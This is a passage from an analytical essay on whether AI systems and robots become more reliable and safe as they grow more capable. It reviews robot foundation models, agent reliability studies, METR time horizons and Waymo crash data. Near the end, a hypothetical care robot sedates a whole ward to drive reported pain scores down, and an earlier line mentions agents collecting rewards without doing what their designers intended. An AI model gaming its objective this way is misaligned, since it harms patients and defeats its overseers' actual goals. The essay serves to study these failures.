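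Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the way organisms pick out what is relevant, but argue that an algorithm always works inside a frame that others have supplied, even if only indirectly, through training. They conclude that no algorithm can capture the process completely and compare this with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorems are about proof and do not show that organisms can do what algorithms cannot. The conclusion also gives a hospital no way to judge how much a machine will miss, or whether it will overlook something minor, such as vitamins, or something critical, such as insulin.

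A bacterium also works inside a frame it did not choose. It inherited the receptors that determine which chemicals it can detect. A substance that fitted its sugar receptor but gave no energy would presumably attract it as strongly as sugar does, and it would starve there. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that bacteria evolve and that people change their frames within a lifetime. That is true, and it makes flexibility in new situations the thing to measure in both machines and animals.

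The fourth step is therefore half right. Language models do get their judgement largely from people, but it can still be good. Its limits should depend on what those people wrote down. In the SciTechDaily article, Denning gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. Similarly, a nurse could not say exactly how she turns a frail patient without hurting him, and no textbook explains it. If the stakes view is right about anything we can measure, machines should do worst at work like this, which relies on physical skill that people can't put into words and in which conditions change from one patient to the next.

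## How far have robots closed the gap in the physical world?

The prediction that machines will do worst at work like turning a frail patient fits a broader claim about physical skill in Ziyaee and colleagues' Foresight Institute discussion. People, other mammals and birds treat tools as extensions of their bodies, and they can operate devices that nothing in their evolution prepared them for, as when a monkey drives a car. The speakers take this as a sign that animals have general-purpose machinery for learning to control things. Robots remain brittle by comparison, despite the availability of internet-scale data.

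The claim is about adaptation, so the test is how well a robot handles an unfamiliar room, object or task, and how much practice it needs to do well. A robot that folds the same towel perfectly after a year of practice doesn't refute the claim.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to program a computer to play checkers, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to natural selection, which had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. On this account, picking up a cup is a hard problem that feels easy because people evolved the ability long ago and use it without attention. That would explain why programmers failed to write such skills down as rules, but machines might still learn them from examples, as language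 models learned much of the common sense that Cyc's staff could not write down.

### The argument from unknown unknowns

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, including Ziyaee, 2025) argues that more examples will not be enough. It starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can put a probability on, and uncertainty, which nobody can quantify. A hospital knows roughly how often patients fall, which is a risk, but it can't put a probability on an event nobody has thought of. A system is robust to this kind of uncertainty if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

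Lehman and colleagues think that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning excludes such situations from the start. It assumes that the world after training will be the same as the world in training. Designers can vary the training conditions, for example by changing the lighting, but then they have to think of the variations themselves. The standard objective also limits how far ahead a system looks, because training maximises the expected value of

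G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps later counts for about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one. A care robot that makes ten decisions a second would then practically ignore anything more than two minutes away, including a pressure sore that develops next week.

Training also usually treats each attempt at a task as a separate episode. A robot may finish slightly faster by straining its motors, which hardly matters in one episode but adds up over its working life. Another problem is that averages hide variation. Lehman and colleagues compare two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, one give or take 5 minutes and the other give or take 20. Anyone with a train to catch would prefer the first, but a system that optimizes only the average would treat them as equal.

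Evolution depends on none of these assumptions. On their account, each lineage is a bet on how to survive. Evolution keeps producing varied lineages, species create new problems for one another, and lineages that can't cope die out, however long they have lasted. Any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships. Conditions there were very different from those they had evolved in, yet they outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. Lehman and colleagues call evolution's strategy diversify-and-filter. Machine learning mostly relies on anticipate-and-train, in which designers collect the problems they can think of, train one system on them and hope that it generalises.

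The mussels are a biased sample because we don't hear about the species that died in the ballast tanks. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted predators drove them into decline. Evolution also produces robustness by letting many variants fail, which a hospital can't do with patients.

Natural selection works over generations, whereas the monkey learns to drive within one lifetime. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) try to connect the two by reviewing hypotheses that the brain produces varied patterns of activity and keeps those that work. The immune system does something similar when it learns to recognise substances that neither the person nor any ancestor has encountered. If brains work this way, an animal can run its own diversify-and-filter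 search within its lifetime. However, Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that neural Darwinism, the best-known version of the idea, has won limited support.

The claim that reinforcement learning excludes the unknown is also too strong as a claim about the mathematics. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) presents a version in which an agent encounters states it did not know existed and gives them a neutral starting value. The paper proves a limit on how much reward this agent loses while it learns, and the limit is comparable to those for methods that never face such surprises. But the limit applies to total losses over many episodes, so it does not rule out a serious failure in the first one, such as a robot dropping a patient.

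Lehman and colleagues concede that nothing in principle prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter methods. The blind spot they describe is a habit of the field, which researchers could change.

### Six computations that machines may lack

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes a list of what present systems are missing. He argues that every organism, from an amoeba to a mammal, has to perform six basic computations to stay alive:

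- adjusting its effort to the demand
- selecting the inputs that matter
- judging what is good or bad for itself
- locating itself and other things
- distinguishing itself from its surroundings
- changing with experience

Page then matches familiar AI failures to items on the list that AI lacks or does poorly. Systems that collect a reward without doing what their designers wanted have no sense of what is good or bad for themselves. Agents that lose their place in a long task are poor at locating themselves, and models that stay fixed after training can't change with experience. He also sides with the stakes view, and thinks that a machine whose continued operation doesn't depend on what it does can only simulate these computations.

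Page calls the theory a working hypothesis and grants that engineers have ordinary explanations for each failure. But it makes one risky prediction, that adding the computations one at a time, as separate engineering fixes, will not be enough. Robots are a good test of this because they have nothing at stake and their makers improve them through such fixes.

### How robot foundation models work

Much recent progress comes from robot foundation models, large networks that learn from many tasks, rooms and robots at once. Engineers build one popular type, the vision-language-action model, by taking a model that already connects images with words and training it on recordings of movement. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of them, and the model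 then produces a new sequence from new images.

These models learn mainly by imitating recorded movements, so the discount factor is often irrelevant to them. Lehman and colleagues' first complaint still applies, because imitation also depends on the world continuing to resemble the recordings.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this type with about 5 billion parameters, made by the company Physical Intelligence. They write that earlier models could not solve new tasks by recombining skills, and often struggled even with instructions from their own training. To help fix this, they trained the model on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations. A model trained on this mixture tends to average the good and the bad, so they labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. They can then prompt the finished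 model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. A second model generates a picture of how the scene should look a little later, which gives the robot more detail than the instruction "open the fridge door".

According to Ai and colleagues, the model folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on folding laundry. It did as well as expert human operators when they first tried the task with that robot by remote control. This is close to the skill with an unfamiliar body that impresses Ziyaee and colleagues in animals. However, this is a company's account of its own product, and folding a shirt with an unfamiliar robot by remote control is much harder than folding it by hand. The robot also had help with some new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person could talk it through the steps, and the engineers could then use those instructions to train it to work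 alone.

### What happens as data and models grow

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) tested 25 tasks on three types of robot and found that success rose steadily as the training recordings grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi recorded people doing everyday tasks with hand-held grippers. It trained copies of a model on different amounts of these recordings, then gave each copy the same training on robot data. It tested the robots on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robots had practised these tasks, but never in the test rooms or with the test objects.

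Without the gripper recordings, the robots succeeded 26% of the time. Success rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of recordings, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. With all 20,000 hours, success also rose with model size, from 61% to 75% to 79% for models with roughly 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters.

These figures imply that failures fell from 47% to 31% and then to 25%, or by about a fifth each time the recordings doubled. If that continued, it would take about 4 million hours of recordings to bring failures down to 5% and about 800 million to reach 1%. Three measurements can't establish that pattern, and more varied recordings might reduce failures faster. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments variety often helped more than repetition. Still, the failure rate is falling, though slowly, and shows no sign of a floor like the one that stopped the imaginary ward robot at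 four errors per thousand doses.

Xiaomi also tested its model on four tasks that were absent from its robot data: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. After an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task, the model succeeded in 30 of 40 trials (75%), with ten trials per task. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 16 of 40 (40%) with the same demonstrations. The true rates probably lie between 60% and 86% for Xiaomi's model and between 26% and 55% for π0.5, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, though Xiaomi ran both models itself. Results for single tasks are much less certain. For example, seven successes out of ten at refilling the printer are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

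A test in simulated kitchens allows a finer comparison because it separates tasks a model has practised from tasks that combine skills in new ways. ABot-M0.6 was the best earlier model overall.

| Task in the simulated kitchen | ABot-M0.6 | Xiaomi's model |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill, practised | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Combination of skills, practised | 48.3% | 57.1% |
| Combination of skills, never practised | 7.9% | 32.1% |

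The two models were almost equal at single skills, but Xiaomi's was four times as successful at combinations it had never practised. The gain was largest in the bottom row, which suggests that training did more than improve familiar movements. Because the models differ in more than the amount of training, we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from scale. Xiaomi's 32% success rate on new combinations is also still low. On the open-ended instructions in another simulated benchmark, its model beat all its rivals with a success rate of 3.6%.

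Other benchmarks also report discouraging results. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested models on tasks inside and outside the range of their training and found that they still had limited ability to generalise without further practice. It recommends broader training data and better ways of combining sight, language and action, rather than relying on larger models alone. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model, and found that π0.5 generalised better to changes in things such as colours and lighting. With nothing changed, though, π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of one-armed and 13% of two-armed attempts, against 29% and 45% for ACT. Because π0.5 started with lower success rates, it had less room to get worse when conditions changed. *Colosseum V2* also suggests that π0.5 may have needed more practice than it got because it is larger.

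### Data, touch and practice

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how people move. Creating one by operating robots by hand is slow and expensive. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortage a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train large language models. Xiaomi's full collection of movement data runs to more than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Hours of reading and hours of movement are not directly comparable, but the difference is still enormous. Goldberg thinks conventional engineering can make robots useful enough to put to work, and they would then gather data on the job. If he is right, the gap is one of degree and will narrow as the data accumulates.

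Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba robot vacuum, objects that much of the data is the wrong kind. Human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record, so he doesn't expect robots to become dexterous by watching people. A nurse turning a patient, for example, can feel him stiffen before it is visible.

A limit set by the senses would look different from a shortage of data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole, stack narrow blocks and roll a ball to a target. They varied how much error each task allowed and estimated how many demonstrations the robot needed to reach a given success rate. The results fitted this formula:

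log N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the error the task allows, c is the limit of the system's precision, and m and n are constants fitted to the results. The number of demonstrations needed rises more and more steeply as P approaches c. For example, if a task that allows 4 millimetres more error than c needs 10 times a baseline number of demonstrations, a task that allows 2 millimetres more needs 100 times the baseline, and one that allows 1 millimetre more needs 10,000 times the baseline.

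For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres, and by the formula no number of demonstrations would be enough for a tighter fit. But c fell when Xu and colleagues added a camera at the robot's wrist or used better demonstrations. Their arm had no sense of touch, so the experiment doesn't test Brooks's claim directly, but it supports the idea that poor senses can set a limit that more data won't remove. The limit is extrapolated, since the tightest fit they tried was 4 millimetres. Even if it is real, adding a camera can lower it, so it doesn't separate machines from living things.

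People's lead looks largest when we count practice. Most adults can refill an unfamiliar printer after reading the instructions for a minute. Xiaomi's robot had about ten hours of demonstrations and still failed three times in ten. But the adult has been handling objects since infancy. At 16 waking hours a day, a 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, which is not far from the length of Xiaomi's recordings. By that count, the person and the robot have had similar amounts of experience, and the person has learned far more from it.

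Having something to lose may be one reason people learn more efficiently than robots. A child who touches a hot stove won't do it again, whereas a single rare accident can be lost among thousands of ordinary examples in a robot's training, as Lehman and colleagues point out. The child also remembers the occasion. Researchers have built systems that store individual episodes to guide later actions, but few people use them. People can also feel what they handle and immediately see what their own movements do, while Xiaomi's model learned mostly from recordings of somebody else's hands. The comparison doesn't show which of these advantages is responsible for people's greater efficiency.

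The timing of learning also matters. According to *Teach and Grow*, the known scaling laws for robots mostly describe improvement before a robot starts work or within one attempt at a task. They don't directly describe how a working robot could turn one day's experience into a lasting skill that helps with the next job, as a nurse does throughout her first month on a new ward.

### Why slow progress is not enough

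*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) cites the slow progress of robots and driverless cars to argue that statistical reasoning is unsuitable as the core of an AI system, because the world keeps changing in unexpected ways. But we would expect the same slow progress if robots had too little data, or if they couldn't feel what they were holding. Neither would show that statistical learning is the wrong method, or that a robot needs something to lose. Moravec's explanation would also lead us to expect slow progress, since a skill that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to refine may take engineers a few decades.

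The stakes view would gain stronger support if failures levelled off well above zero while data, models and sensors kept improving, or if a new task took as many hours of practice no matter how much a robot had already learned. So far the results lean the other way. Xiaomi's curve has not levelled off, and the company attributes its lead over π0.5 after the same hours of practice to earlier large-scale training and careful adaptation to its robots.

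However, none of these experiments fully tests how robots handle the unplanned events that Lehman and colleagues have in mind, because researchers chose the unfamiliar rooms, objects and tasks. A particular sofa may be new to the robot, but it is a familiar kind of object and somebody planned for it to be there. For a fuller test, researchers would have to leave robots at work for months in homes and on wards, let them learn as they went, and compare their failures with those of people new to the same place.

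## Do more capable systems become more reliable?

Robots have not worked on wards long enough to show how they fail there, but AI agents and driverless cars have longer records. AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks on a computer, and researchers have tested them on the same tasks many times. Driverless cars have carried passengers on city streets for years. We can use both records to compare how capability and reliability have grown.

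### What an average hides

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten completes eight tasks in a row only 43% of the time, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. Failures also compound within a long task. If all 100 steps of a task must go right, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

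This arithmetic assumes that each step fails independently and that nobody corrects a mistake. An agent that checks its own work can do better. Failures can also be concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose two agents each try ten tasks repeatedly and succeed in 90% of their attempts. Agent A always completes the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth, while agent B has a one in ten chance of failing each task. A hospital could use agent A safely by giving the tenth task to a nurse, but somebody would have to check all of agent B's work.

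### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) develops measures that distinguish agents like these. The Princeton researchers took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time, robust if it copes when conditions change, and predictable if its confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is used narrowly to mean that failures do limited harm.

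Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, including refunds and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

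Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a separate language model to check for broken rules and rate how serious the errors were.

| Dimension | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
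| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | Low for all models |
| Consistency | Same mix of actions | Much better than the order of actions |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | Varies between runs |
| Consistency | Same cost and time | Varies widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Coping with failed tools | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness | Coping with changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
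| Robustness | Coping with reworded instructions | Differs greatly between models |
| Predictability | Calibration: confidence matches the success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Predictability | Discrimination: more confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score, which combines the two above | Better on τ-bench |
| Safety | Keeping to the rules | Clearly better in recent models |
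| Safety | Severity of violations | Mostly low to moderate |

Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Most agents coped well when a tool crashed, but some, oddly, did much worse when a user said "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, so users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. On GAIA, recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but didn't get better at picking out the tasks they would fail.

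Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because an average could hide rare catastrophes. Their safety score can hide them too, because it multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from one. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. Most hospitals would prefer an agent that commits only mild violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 10% of tasks, but that agent scores lower, at 0.975.

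### How the consistency formula works

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averaging the results over all tasks. The formula comes from p(1 − p), the variance of a result that is either success or failure. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

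If p is 0.5, the score is 0, because the agent's result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64, although both are 90% accurate. With only five runs per task, the scores are somewhat too high, and even tossing a coin would score about 0.2 on average rather than 0.

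Because the consistency formula is nonlinear, consistency can lag behind accuracy for a while and then catch up quickly, even if the agent keeps improving in the same way. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 50% to 70%. Its consistency rises only from 0 to 0.16. If the success rate then rises another 20 points, to 90%, consistency reaches 0.64.

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also score well because a model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for why some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

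### Why the gap might not last

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong. One is that their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they settled it before running the experiments. Another is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since people may tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors are unpredictable. They reply to this second point that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

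Their third reason is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If each step took two years, an agent at 90% would need four years to reach 99.9% and eight to reach 99.999%.

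The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each. The researchers minimized the randomness in the models' output wherever they could control it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

Calibration and rule-following improved most. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for them deliberately, but can't confirm it because companies keep their training secret. If that suspicion is right, developers can train models to be more reliable in at least some ways, as the capability view predicts, but these improvements don't come automatically with general ability. The models also became better calibrated without gaining anything to lose, which the stakes view doesn't predict.

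### How long a task an agent can be trusted with

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliably AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task length at which an agent has a given chance of success. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the two-hour tasks. METR usually runs each task six times, then fits a curve relating success to length. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

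The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how the two horizons relate. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task then halves over a fixed period, as a radioactive sample does:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here S is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The chance falls to 80% when t is about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it.

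Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was much less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. Ord's model also predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, while METR's curve implies that it failed 20%.

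So slips that accumulate at a steady rate explain only some of its failures. Some short tasks are beyond a model for reasons unrelated to their length. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer can use testing to identify the tasks it always fails and give those to people. The tasks on which it is inconsistent are harder to manage, because one successful trial doesn't show that the next will succeed.

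The horizons have grown quickly. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Blockchain News, which is not a strong source, gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. Nine months earlier, METR had put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If these figures are right, a leading model now succeeds 80% of the time at the kind of task that GPT-5 completed half the time, although METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

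METR says the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. This supports the capability view, because it means agents can do increasingly long tasks *at a fixed level of reliability*. But at the reliability a hospital would want, agents may still be limited to very short tasks. Under Ord's model, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, and the result for Opus 4.5 suggests the true figure could be shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

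METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

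### Whether errors become more random

Two unreliable robots may need different remedies. One might always give the evening dose an hour late, while the other gives it early on some nights and late on others. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the part that changes from one attempt to the next variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to ask whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing inconsistent things. They split the error as follows:

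error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. They therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

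As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Making these models larger reduced bias (systematic error) much faster than variance (inconsistency).

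A model can become more reliable even as its incoherence rises, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, with 0.20 from bias and 0.20 from variance. A larger one has a total error of 0.20, with 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, but the larger model is more reliable because both its bias and its variance are lower. On the hardest questions in the Qwen3 experiment, overall performance improved with size, and variance became the limiting factor because it shrank more slowly than bias.

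Averaging several answers also reduces random errors, but not systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of the variance, while bias did not change. A pharmacist could use this method to check a dose before giving it, but averaging can't correct an injection that has already been given.

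They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. However, the tasks they used had clear correct answers, and they believed the training objectives suited those tasks well. They warn that with a badly specified objective, bias could become the main source of error as models improve. The models they tested are also well behind today's best.

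Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, but they don't suggest that having something to lose makes an intelligent being consistent.

### Driverless cars

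Driverless cars are the strongest counterexample to the view that reliability depends on having something at stake. A driver who causes a crash may lose her life, licence or savings, while the software that drives a robotaxi loses nothing and keeps driving the rest of the fleet. If the view were right, people should drive much more safely than these cars.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

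| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. They were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The improvement was greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169 expected, but these include cases in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind.

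The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busier areas have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

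Waymo's own researchers designed this method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, has also done an independent check.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with the federal road safety regulator from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction is probably between 59% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. The results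 varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, and it covers cities that get little snow. The company does not yet report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. It also combines all versions of its software, so the figures don't show whether one version was worse than another.

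The human baseline includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A defender of the stakes view could say that stakes protect people only when they are paying attention, and that the fair comparison is with a sober, alert driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its tests, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and alert, so their crash rate can't be calculated. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, still under peer review when Waymo described it, is a partial substitute. In that study, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers of recent car models, which tend to have better safety features.

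The reply about attention also weakens the stakes view. Drunk drivers have as much to lose as sober ones and drive anyway, so having something to lose isn't enough to make a driver reliable. The Waymo record shows that a driver can be reliable on ordinary city streets without having anything to lose.

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas thousands of robotaxis may run the same software and share its flaws. A low average crash rate so far doesn't rule out many of them failing in the same way in an unfamiliar situation. Waymo answers that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet events that any one person sees rarely, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. That experience is good evidence about how the cars handle rare events that happen somewhere every week, but weaker evidence about how they would handle events nobody has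 yet encountered, the kind that concerned Lehman and colleagues.

### How much of the record belongs to the car

Nobody has measured how a Waymo car would perform without the company's support. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote human agent, and Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. Its staff test each new software version before release and write a safety case, a formal argument that the risk is acceptable. They also decide where the cars may drive. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, and the regulator can investigate if the reports look inconsistent.

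When a cyclist swerves or another driver runs a red light, the car has no time to consult a remote agent and must brake or steer by itself. Its results at intersections and with pedestrians are therefore probably due largely to its own sensors and software. Remote help matters more when the car has time to stop and request it, for instance at an unusual road closure. To do so, the car has to detect its own uncertainty, an ability that has improved slowly in AI agents tested on GAIA.

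Simulation isolates the driving more directly. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Software that never drinks or speeds would avoid many of the crashes in the first group without any special skill. The 82% is therefore better evidence of skill, though it comes from the company's own simulation.

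A stakes theorist could still say that the concern for safety comes from Waymo's engineers and managers, who can lose their jobs, their investors' money and the public's trust. The record is compatible with that. But the theorist would then no longer be claiming that the *driver* must have something to lose, only that somebody responsible for the driver must.

Waymo's history also fits poorly with a simple version of the capability view. The project took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, at first in only one city. Its reliability came from long work on a single task, with staff checking each release, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose agent would become equally reliable just by getting better at its benchmarks.

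Comparing several companies that work under the same federal rules would help separate the effect of the software from the effect of regulation. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. But the rules don't require companies to disclose how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

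## Does safety follow from capability?

Crash rates are a fair test of a driverless car because nearly everyone agrees that a good trip is one where the passenger arrives and nobody gets hurt. With many other tasks, the goal can be wrong. Suppose a hospital tells its care robot to bring down the pain scores that patients report at breakfast. The robot discovers that heavily sedated patients report no pain, so it sedates the whole ward. It does this every night without error, so it would get a perfect score for consistency.

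Greater reliability would stop the robot from missing doses, but it would make the mass sedation worse. To prevent the sedation, the robot needs the right goal as well as the skill to reach it.

### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) surveys research that offers two main explanations. One is that designers get the reward wrong. They may give the right things the wrong weights, for example by penalising a dose that is ten minutes late as heavily as a dose of the wrong drug. They may measure a substitute for what they care about, such as patients' silence instead of their comfort. Or they may measure the right thing too narrowly. A robot that gets credit for patients' health only while they are on the ward has no reason to prepare them for going home.

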